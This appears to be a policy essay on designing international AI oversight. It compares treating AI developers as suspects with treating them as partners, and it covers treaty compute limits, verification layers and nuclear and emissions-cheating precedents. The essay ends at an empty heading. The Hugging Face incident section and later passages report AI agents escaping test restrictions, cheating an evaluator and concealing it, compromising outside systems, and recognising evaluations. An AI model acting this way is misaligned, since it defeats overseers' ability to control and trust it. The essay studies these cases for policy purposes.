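# AI developers as suspects or as partners in international AI oversight

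## The two approaches and the question between them

International oversight of advanced AI means that a body answerable to many governments checks the work of the organisations that build the most capable AI systems. Governments have created such bodies for nuclear material, chemical weapons and civil aviation. For AI, the United Nations has so far set up a scientific panel and a forum for talks, neither of which can send inspectors into a laboratory. In 2026, heads of government, the UN Secretary-General and the heads of several AI companies asked for stronger oversight.

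Anyone who designs a stronger oversight body has to decide how it will treat AI companies. It can treat them as possible violators whose statements need checking, or as partners who share information because they also want to solve a safety problem that is still open. That choice affects much else, including how much information the companies will volunteer.

### Developers, states and two kinds of danger

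A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are two examples. A developer's *host state* is the country whose law governs the developer and which can permit or forbid outside access to it. The United States and China host most frontier developers, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, an overview of current proposals. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The same administration made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. No international body has such power,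 and in practice one would need the host state's consent to acquire it over a developer.

*Misuse* is harm that people or states deliberately cause with an AI system. *Loss of control* is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot readily stop. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control more broadly. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), it describes a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, whether or not harm results. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) places twelve scenarios from the literature on scales of severity and persistence and separates three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. These distinctions matter to an overseer who must decide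 which episodes developers have to report.

### What each approach assumes and asks for

*Adversarial verification* checks compliance with methods meant to work even if the developer, or the state behind it, is trying to cheat. The overseer requires a *declaration*, a formal statement of sites, computing power, models or activities, and then sends inspectors to compare it with what they find. Because a laboratory also holds legitimate secrets, inspectors usually work under *managed access*, agreed limits that protect those secrets while still letting inspectors answer their question. The overseer then measures the result against a rule. A mismatch is evidence of a breach and may lead to penalties or diplomatic pressure.

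In a *cooperative safety partnership*, developers share models, data and incident reports with overseers to solve a common technical problem. This approach assumes that the developer wants to avoid accidents but does not fully know how. The overseer wants material that an inspector would struggle to extract, above all the *self-report*, a developer's own disclosure of an incident or breach before an overseer finds it. To get such reports, the overseer may offer a *safe harbour*, a rule that lowers or removes penalties for those who report or cooperate. It may also arrange an *embedded assessment*, in which outside evaluators, usually working on the developer's premises, have access to its internal systems, staff and documents. The overseer uses what it learns to improve tests and warn other developers, without needing to reach a verdict on the company that supplied the information.

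Treating developers as suspects gives them reasons to evade inspectors and write less down. Partnership risks *regulatory capture*, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, and *complacency*, in which people share an inadequately checked belief that risks are under control. Some designs therefore start with cooperation and plan for *escalation* to tougher measures if a developer fails to cooperate.

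The industries that people cite as models for AI oversight tend to be overseen on one assumption or the other. Anews reported that Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* prefers aviation, arguing that governments closely guarded nuclear technology from the start, while AI is already part of daily life. Aviation is a good model for incident reporting and common technical rules, but it helps less with a state that wants to hide a military project, which nuclear inspectors have to plan for.

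### Why the choice depends on the danger

If the danger is misuse by a state, or by a developer acting for one, voluntary reports are least useful in the most dangerous cases. A government that builds an AI system to attack other countries' networks knows what it is doing and has every reason to conceal it, so it will lie in its reports, even if honest developers file accurate ones.

The developer's role is different when outsiders misuse its AI, because the violator is then a customer and the developer controls access. The developer can also see the customer's requests, which an international overseer cannot. The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* quotes a warning from the UN panel's first report, of July 2026, that advanced AI could let novices act maliciously in fields such as fraud, cybersecurity and biotechnology.

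When the concern is loss of control, the developer may not have the facts either. Its staff may discover late, or never, that a model has been acting against instructions, and they have no proven way to prevent it from happening again. The same UN report found that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. An inspector may therefore learn more by working alongside the developer's engineers than by looking for information the developer is hiding.

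AI developers can face the same danger as everyone else and still have a conflict of interest. A company that delays a model for more tests bears most of the cost of the delay and may fall behind its rivals, while people outside the company would bear much of the harm from an accident. Its managers can therefore skip a precaution even if they sincerely fear losing control of AI. A partnership can rely on their wish to avoid disaster, but not on their willingness to spend as much on avoiding it as the rest of the world would want.

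Overseers of AI also face a problem that nuclear inspectors do not, because AI systems under test have tried to conceal what they did. A developer could therefore give an overseer a false report in good faith, so some checks designed for dishonest companies might be worth having even between partners who trust each other.

Speakers at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 called for measures that draw on both approaches. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification.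 Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards and fast, accurate incident reporting. A weapons ban needs inspectors who expect some parties to cheat, while incident reporting works only if developers are willing to come forward.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf without a prompt for each step. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions, communicated across test runs OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and, in July, those of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI. No person directed the individual steps, according to the web summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief in which the UN's Independent International Scientific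 Panel on AI examined the case. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not yet released. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period under examination.

One interpretation is that the firm was negligent. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reproduces a passage from the brief that lists simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel itself says the default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. An overseer who takes this view will want the right to inspect test environments and to penalise companies that run dangerous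 tests in badly isolated ones.

The panel considered another explanation more serious, which was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to cheat. The brief adds that making such a system better at planning does not fix the problem and can make it worse, because the system then pursues the wrong objective more effectively. On this view, OpenAI ran into a problem that any developer may face, and the useful response is to find out how it arose and tell other developers.

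Evidence from other laboratories gives this second explanation some support. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic reported that its systems had reached third parties' systems during evaluations. Bengio told the Security Council that models from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Anthropic's case is ambiguous, though, because a configuration error had given its systems internet access, which is again a lapse in ordinary security. The evidence would be stronger if laboratories that isolate their tests well saw the same behaviour.

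Both explanations can be true of the same company. A firm can leave a test environment insecure and also train agents that exploit the weakness for reasons the firm does not understand. Penalties might make the environment more secure, but they would not show anyone how to train agents that behave differently. Researchers need cases from many developers to learn that, and the UN panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The panel had no right of its own to inspect OpenAI, and its brief relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, on wider research and on an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

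### Where matters stand in December 2026

International bodies still cannot inspect frontier developers. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, wrote in July 2026 that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, and that countries had no shared system for reporting incidents across borders. None of the declarations that followed provided such staff or such a system. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do test models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, and some developers have begun to give independent evaluators staff-level access. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the UN's own AI institutions, the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, exist to assess evidence and build agreement among countries.

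Accascina would begin with a small UN evaluation unit and invite the laboratories to extend to it the agreements they already honour in London and Washington. He concedes that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in this, but replies that a similar rivalry between Washington and Moscow seemed to rule out nuclear safeguards in 1953, four years before the IAEA was founded. The precedent shows that rivals can change their minds, but it is little help in predicting whether the United States and China will.

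The most prominent demand for a new institution came on 21 September 2026, when Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories address three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
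- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should look into founding an international body that would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI capabilities pass certain thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the European Commission. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission supported the Call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were absent on 22 September.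 The absence of the United States and China matters most, because an inspector would need their permission to reach most of the developers in question. The Call is not binding. Hindustan Times noted that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Its signatories also left open what sort of body they want. Verification and mandatory tests suggest that some developers might cheat, while shared incident reports depend on developers being candid.

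In an October letter, about 400 scientists asked for an international body on containment and incident reporting, which both concern loss of control more than deliberate misuse. Singapore had already proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, with the IAEA as its example for verification. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, acknowledged that countries do not trust one another. He wanted to start with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports, so cooperation would come before inspection.

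On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought companies and governments together behind the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The developers who signed promised to publish the known risks of their systems, allow qualified independent experts to evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the text is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Macron later argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles, according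 to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). If governments acted on that idea, countries that host no frontier developer would gain some leverage over developers that do not cooperate.

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks and to set up independent, credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Three days earlier, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said of the proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

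The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to build support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Biometric Update points out that even if states negotiate a convention, they will still have to decide whether one country would accept another's evaluation of a model, and whether the international body would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

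## Verification designed for a developer that may cheat

Adversarial verification starts with a rule and a declaration. Independent measurement then checks the declaration, and any anomaly leads to a demand for access, a finding and a consequence. A developer that cheats escapes if any of these steps fails. Nobody has yet carried out the whole process on an AI developer, so the evidence consists of designs, experts' judgements and the record of weapons treaties.

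### Why build checks before there is trust

Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that the United States and China should cooperate on AI safety before they rebuild trust, reversing the order people often suggest. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that Cold War rivals used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions. Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and Washington is not much reassured by safety pledges that outsiders cannot check. Dong proposes that third parties run tests that others can repeat, and that AI systems keep tamper-evident records of their actions. Dong argues that AI verification must be "no less adversarial" than arms control, whose designers assumed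 that states might evade it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reach a similar conclusion from a much more pessimistic premise. They believe that developers are not on track to control superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, and that building it too early could kill everyone. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China stop large training runs and restrict the research behind them. They doubt that voluntary monitoring of chips could provide enough assurance, because some owners would refuse and each government would assume the other was hiding chips. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty.

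Companies could also gain from verification. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if inspectors could check how buyers use the chips, governments might replace some of these bans with narrower rules and let companies sell more. The RAND working paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed, is based on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts.

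Some rules need more reliable checks than others. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence even once, so a single missed violation could defeat the treaty. A rule that developers must test models before release could still work if the checks missed an occasional violation.

### A rule that an inspector can check

Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a ban on building "dangerous AI" is a poor rule for an inspector. The MIRI draft therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires advance approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, while smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models has a lower limit of 10²³. The main limit is strict enough to rule out a training run like that of DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August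 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Operations can be counted only on computers that inspectors know about, so the draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects almost no private individuals. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could therefore do a small training run in secret, but a banned one would take years.

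The weakness of this rule is that its thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. If that continued for three years, a capability that had taken 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²². After five years, it would take fewer than 10²² and the training would need no approval. The draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without the governing council's approval.

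MIRI's proposal also restricts research that would make training more efficient, which is much harder to police than chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could conceivably keep track of them. It accepts that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware might escape notice.

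Baker and colleagues show that many rules, not just those that count operations, can be expressed as a measurable property of a model, its data or its code. For example, a rule could require developers to test a model at regular intervals during training or to filter certain requests once it is in use. They warn that a limit on operations or a benchmark score may still fail to capture what policymakers want to prevent, and they leave it to others to write good rules.

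### The declaration

A developer would declare which large computing clusters it owns and what it uses them for. Under the MIRI draft, governments would submit a register of clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Before any training run that needs permission, inspectors would see all the code and data and an estimate of the number of operations.

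Baker and colleagues break down what an inspector must then confirm into four claims:

1. The developer really did the training or deployment that it declared.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires.
3. Nobody ran a large undeclared job in a declared data centre.
4. No large undeclared clusters exist.

A developer can therefore cheat by lying about a job, by openly declaring a forbidden one and hoping that nobody notices, or by leaving something out. A sensible cheat will violate whichever claim inspectors check least well. Suppose inspectors would catch a violation of the first three claims 90% of the time but an undeclared cluster only 20% of the time. The whole system then has about a 20% chance of catching a sensible cheat. Iraq's hidden nuclear programme showed how much can go on outside the places inspectors check.

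Honest organisations can also submit incomplete declarations because they never kept the records. Anna August, who audits AI systems, asks organisations for logs of systems accessing data outside their role, or of problems that staff caught before any harm was done. August (2026) says in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that most have none. Engineers at one university learned from access logs that a chatbot had opened students' personal records. They fixed the fault but kept no record of the incident. Inspectors therefore can't treat a missing record as evidence unless a rule required the organisation to keep it.

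### Six layers of independent measurement

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. They believe a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for one another's failures.

| Layer | What the inspector examines | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code and data that a chip ran | Attackers have often broken such features, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
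| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest taps need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings, set against the declared work | The readings are imprecise, so a small hidden job can escape |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | A small and loyal team may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie convincingly |
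| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and cyber intelligence | Third countries find it hard to check the evidence |

Chips that report on themselves would give the clearest view, since the other layers rely on inferring what happened from outside, but they are also the hardest to secure. The owner controls the room where they run, and a rival government may have made them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component that Intel had put through a demanding certification. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Britain's AI Security Institute has used existing chip security to run a confidential safety evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Both were willing partners, so the pilot is little evidence of how the same features would hold up against a hostile state.

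External devices avoid some of these problems because owners can attach them to existing chips and both sides can vet the design. To check a training run, the inspector picks random segments and reruns them on a separate cluster to see whether the results roughly match. Power readings help the inspector estimate how much computing the whole site did. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the data centre's operator would finally have to argue that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation.

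Even a small share of unaccounted chip time can be enough for a prohibited training run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, about 1.1 million are left over. At the speed MIRI assumes for its 16-chip cluster, that is enough for nearly four training runs at the 10²⁴ limit. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to detect larger violations, in which thousands of chips run for several months, and they say a small violation may fall within the sensors' margin of error. A government that wanted to enforce MIRI's limits would need more precise instruments or have to ban most uses of the chips.

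The separate cluster also has to protect the developer's secrets, because a stolen model would be very valuable to a rival. In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and operate the machines, while the developer guards the surrounding room. The model and its data go into the room, and the developer lets little more than a verdict leave it. This form of managed access works only if each side can trust the part of the building that the other controls.

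Whistleblowers and interviews need no new hardware, so they are the easiest checks to set up soon. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, so a violation on that scale would involve many people who might report it. Any of them could also reveal an attempt to tamper with a chip or a sensor. However, as AI systems take over more of the engineering, a developer will need fewer people to carry out a violation.

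Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but that seems overstated for the two that rely on talking to staff. A government that can frighten employees into silence will weaken both its opponents' whistleblower programme and their interviews. Sensors and staff reports are more independent of each other, because a cheat would need different methods to defeat them.

### Physical access in place of missing technology

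Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they examined would need years of research before anyone could use them. They remain hopeful because a government that grants more access can often make up for immature technology. For example, a future chip might prove its location by responding to signals from servers around the world, but an attacker who extracted its secret key could fake the responses. Inspectors could instead start at once by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave.

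Access can also help inspectors check what the chips are doing. Training a model across many machines requires moving large amounts of data between them, while answering users in text requires far less. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly but restrict the group's connection to the rest of the building. The chips could then serve a chatbot efficiently but contribute little to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to watch the cables but would not need to see any code.

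Inspectors have worked this way in other industries. The MIRI draft cites the IAEA's use of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, and the two resident inspectors the US regulator keeps at each commercial nuclear power plant. The draft would require owners to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not verify.

Verifiers also have to find the chips. MIRI expects that intelligence services could easily detect data centres equivalent to 100,000 H100s and could probably detect those equivalent to 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and thinks that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to detect. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several data centres with 5,000 chips each could together carry out a run that inspectors would forbid in a single large one. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory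 onwards, which is easier because a few companies dominate production. Governments would still have to use sales records, police work and intelligence to trace the chips that manufacturers have already sold.

Inspectors would have the least access to the sites where a state would have the best opportunity to cheat. Military and intelligence agencies run large computers and do not want foreign inspectors inside. To make the treaty acceptable to them, the MIRI draft lets sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and less on visits. But automated checks are not yet reliable against a capable state, so a government that wanted to hide a training run would have good reason to put it at one of these sites.

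### From an anomaly to a finding

An anomaly might be a missing chip, two employees who give different accounts of the same month, or a declared job that took longer or used more power than it should have. Such signs often have innocent explanations, such as faulty equipment or bad record-keeping. An AI agent could also use computing power without anyone's permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their tests, and the readings alone would not show whether a person had intended it.

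Baker and colleagues recommend that an inspector respond to ambiguous signs in stages, first by asking for clarification. An inspector who is not satisfied could then begin a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks at one site, require a temporary halt there or impose a partial penalty. Under the MIRI draft, a government would have 36 hours to acknowledge another government's concern and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation.

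If the explanation fails, a government can request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site on its opponent's territory. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch it from outside and search people and vehicles as they left. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would receive more than 20 such inspections a year. A day is little time to move thousands of chips, but it is enough to delete files or stop a training run. Inspectors would then depend on records that the operator could not alter, which again requires tamper-proof equipment.

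A more serious weakness in MIRI's draft treaty is that a challenge inspection requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the information that the treaty's technical body collects and by letting each use its intelligence services to do its own verification. Either country might therefore know enough to accuse the other, but it could not use the treaty to force an inspection.

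Confirming a violation doesn't establish who is responsible. The owner of a data centre may not know what a customer runs on it, and a company may have broken an international rule without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues would require cloud providers and host governments to report violations, so that failing to report one suggests complicity. This gives them a reason to watch their own customers and companies. It could also unfairly implicate a government that lacks the skill to notice a well-hidden violation, so inspectors would need to know what the government could detect before concluding that it was complicit.

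### What happens to a violator

Inspectors usually cannot punish anyone. In nuclear non-proliferation, the IAEA checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could require extra monitoring, make a country give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes on data centres.

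The need for consensus causes trouble here as well, because the United States and China would each have to agree to a finding against itself. A state may take protective action without such a finding if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. In a dispute between the two most important members, enforcement would therefore depend on what one was prepared to do to the other. MIRI intends the threat as a deterrent, and its draft tells members not to retaliate against measured action. But a nuclear power probably would not accept an attack on its data centres just because it had signed such a clause, so an attack prompted by a false alarm could start a war.

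Detection also does not stop a government from violating the agreement openly. Scher and colleagues rely on export controls and sanctions for that case, with stronger measures in reserve.

### The arithmetic of deterrence and error

Some simple calculations with invented numbers show how the steps depend on one another. A developer that weighs costs against benefits complies when its gain from cheating is no more than the chance of detection times the penalty:

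G ≤ p × F

Here G is the gain, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. If a developer would gain $100 million and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $500 million to deter it. If governments penalise only half of the cases that inspectors detect, the penalty must be at least $1 billion. A developer that expects superintelligence to bring it unrivalled wealth or power may not be deterred by any fine that a government could collect.

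Now suppose that a developer has 20 declared sites and is breaking the rules at one of them. Inspectors visit 5 at random and have an 80% chance of seeing the breach if they are at the right place. The chance of detection in one round is

5/20 × 0.8 = 0.20, or 20%.

Four independent rounds raise it to

1 − (1 − 0.20)⁴ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

If the gain from cheating is still $100 million, the penalty needed to deter it falls from $500 million to about $170 million. More frequent inspections can therefore partly replace harsher punishment.

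The 59% figure holds only if each visit gives inspectors an independent chance of finding the breach. If the developer has hidden the breach so well that inspectors who miss it once will always miss it, the figure for four rounds drops to about 55%, and more rounds can never raise it above 80%. If the breach is at a twenty-first site that the developer never declared, random visits to the 20 declared sites will not find it.

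False alarms matter too, particularly when most developers are honest. Suppose that 5% of developers cheat, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among a hypothetical 1,000 developers, 50 would cheat and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged developers, or about 30%, would have cheated.

A second test of the same quality, applied to those 135, would leave 32 cheats and about 10 honest developers, so roughly 77% of those who failed twice would be guilty. But the share of all cheats caught would fall from 80% to 64%. The improvement also depends on the two tests making different errors, because if both wrongly flag the same unusual but legal job, the second adds nothing. This is a good reason to follow an anomaly with questions and a different kind of measurement before anyone discusses punishment.

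### What inspectors can and cannot establish

These methods suit checks on physical things and large amounts of computing. A large data centre takes up space and draws a lot of power, and few factories make its chips. With enough access, inspectors could find out where most of the chips are, roughly how much computing a known site has done, and whether it has done a large training run that the rules forbid. Checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something harmful, as the MIRI draft acknowledges. Small-scale use is harder still to check, and Baker and colleagues point out that a frontier model may be dangerous even when only a few people run it.

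Inspectors are in a much weaker position when they have to judge whether the model of a developer that has followed every rule is safe. Secure hardware can show that they tested the model the public uses and that nobody altered the results, but not that they chose the right tests. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage and that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems. Dong adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

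Under MIRI's ban, an inspector who finds an unauthorised training run above 10²⁴ operations does not need to decide whether the resulting model would have been dangerous. Someone still has to make that judgement for the smaller runs that the treaty allows. The treaty's technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities or behaviour, so its staff would need to know what to look for.

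## Evasion, and the secrecy that suspicion produces

Some companies hide things because they are breaking a rule and intend to carry on, while others hide an accident they would have reported if reporting carried no penalty. Better checks are the obvious response to deliberate evasion, but a harsher inspector may make a frightened company more secretive. Iraq and Volkswagen are well-documented cases of evasion. The evidence that fear of punishment causes secrecy is thinner, and much of it comes from economic theory and from OpenAI's conduct in 2026.

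### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and agreed to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and accounted for the reactor fuel Iraq had declared. Their routine access covered only declared material at agreed points. Iraqi scientists secretly researched uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same centre, and Iraq built larger enrichment plants at sites it never declared. The inspectors' findings about the fuel were accurate, but governments learned almost nothing from them about the weapons programme.

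After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, letting them go anywhere in the country. In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept a team out of a military base while lorries left by another exit. The inspectors followed and photographed the enrichment equipment on board, although soldiers fired warning shots. At each stage, Iraq admitted roughly what it could no longer deny. In July it admitted to enriching uranium, but it denied working on a bomb until inspectors found documents about the design in September. It revealed a further plan, to make one bomb from fuel that the IAEA had been checking, only after a senior official defected in 1995.

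The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997 in response. Under the older agreements, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct. The Protocol helps them judge whether it is also complete, through three main changes:

- A state must declare far more, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site.
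- Inspectors can visit more places at short notice. They normally give 24 hours' warning, but two hours can be enough for another building on a site they are already inspecting.
- Inspectors can take environmental samples, because enrichment leaves traces that are hard to clean up.

The Protocol also lets a state ask for managed access during a visit.

If these rules had applied in the 1980s, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door. Iraq could still have lied, but it would have had to keep many more lies consistent. Even under the Protocol, inspectors cannot search a whole country at will, so they still need a lead to find a hidden site. The Protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have accepted it. Iran applied it for some years without ratifying it, then stopped in February 2021.

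### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Volkswagen cheated on the emissions test itself, so it did not need a secret site. Software in its diesel cars recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

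The researchers who exposed the fraud found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure how American diesel cars performed on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reports the results for three cars, which the engineers fitted with portable instruments and drove over five routes. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the standard in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road too, so the standard was achievable and the instruments were probably not at fault.

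After university engineers found the discrepancy, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California regulators found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, only after California and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had the power to keep its cars off the market, made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

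### The same weaknesses in AI oversight

An AI developer could leave work out of its declaration. The agent that entered an Australian Medicare website in June 2026 was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. An overseer who examined only released products would have had no reason to look at it. Declarations would need to cover models in training and models used only by staff, much as the Additional Protocol extended nuclear declarations beyond material to research and manufacturing.

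A developer that knows an evaluation in advance could also tune a model's results to it, so an overseer should compare test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use. This is harder than it was with cars, because the West Virginia engineers could test vehicles that anyone could buy, whereas outsiders cannot try an unreleased model and the developer keeps the records of how it behaves. A model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the safety report for two OpenAI models, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation than GPT-6 Astra had.

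Late or partial disclosure is the only one of these problems that outsiders have already seen repeatedly. Reuters reported that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all reported cases months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. These companies do not all answer to the same authorities, so fear of one prosecutor cannot explain every delay. Slow detection and embarrassment are likely causes as well.

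### When a company gains by reporting itself

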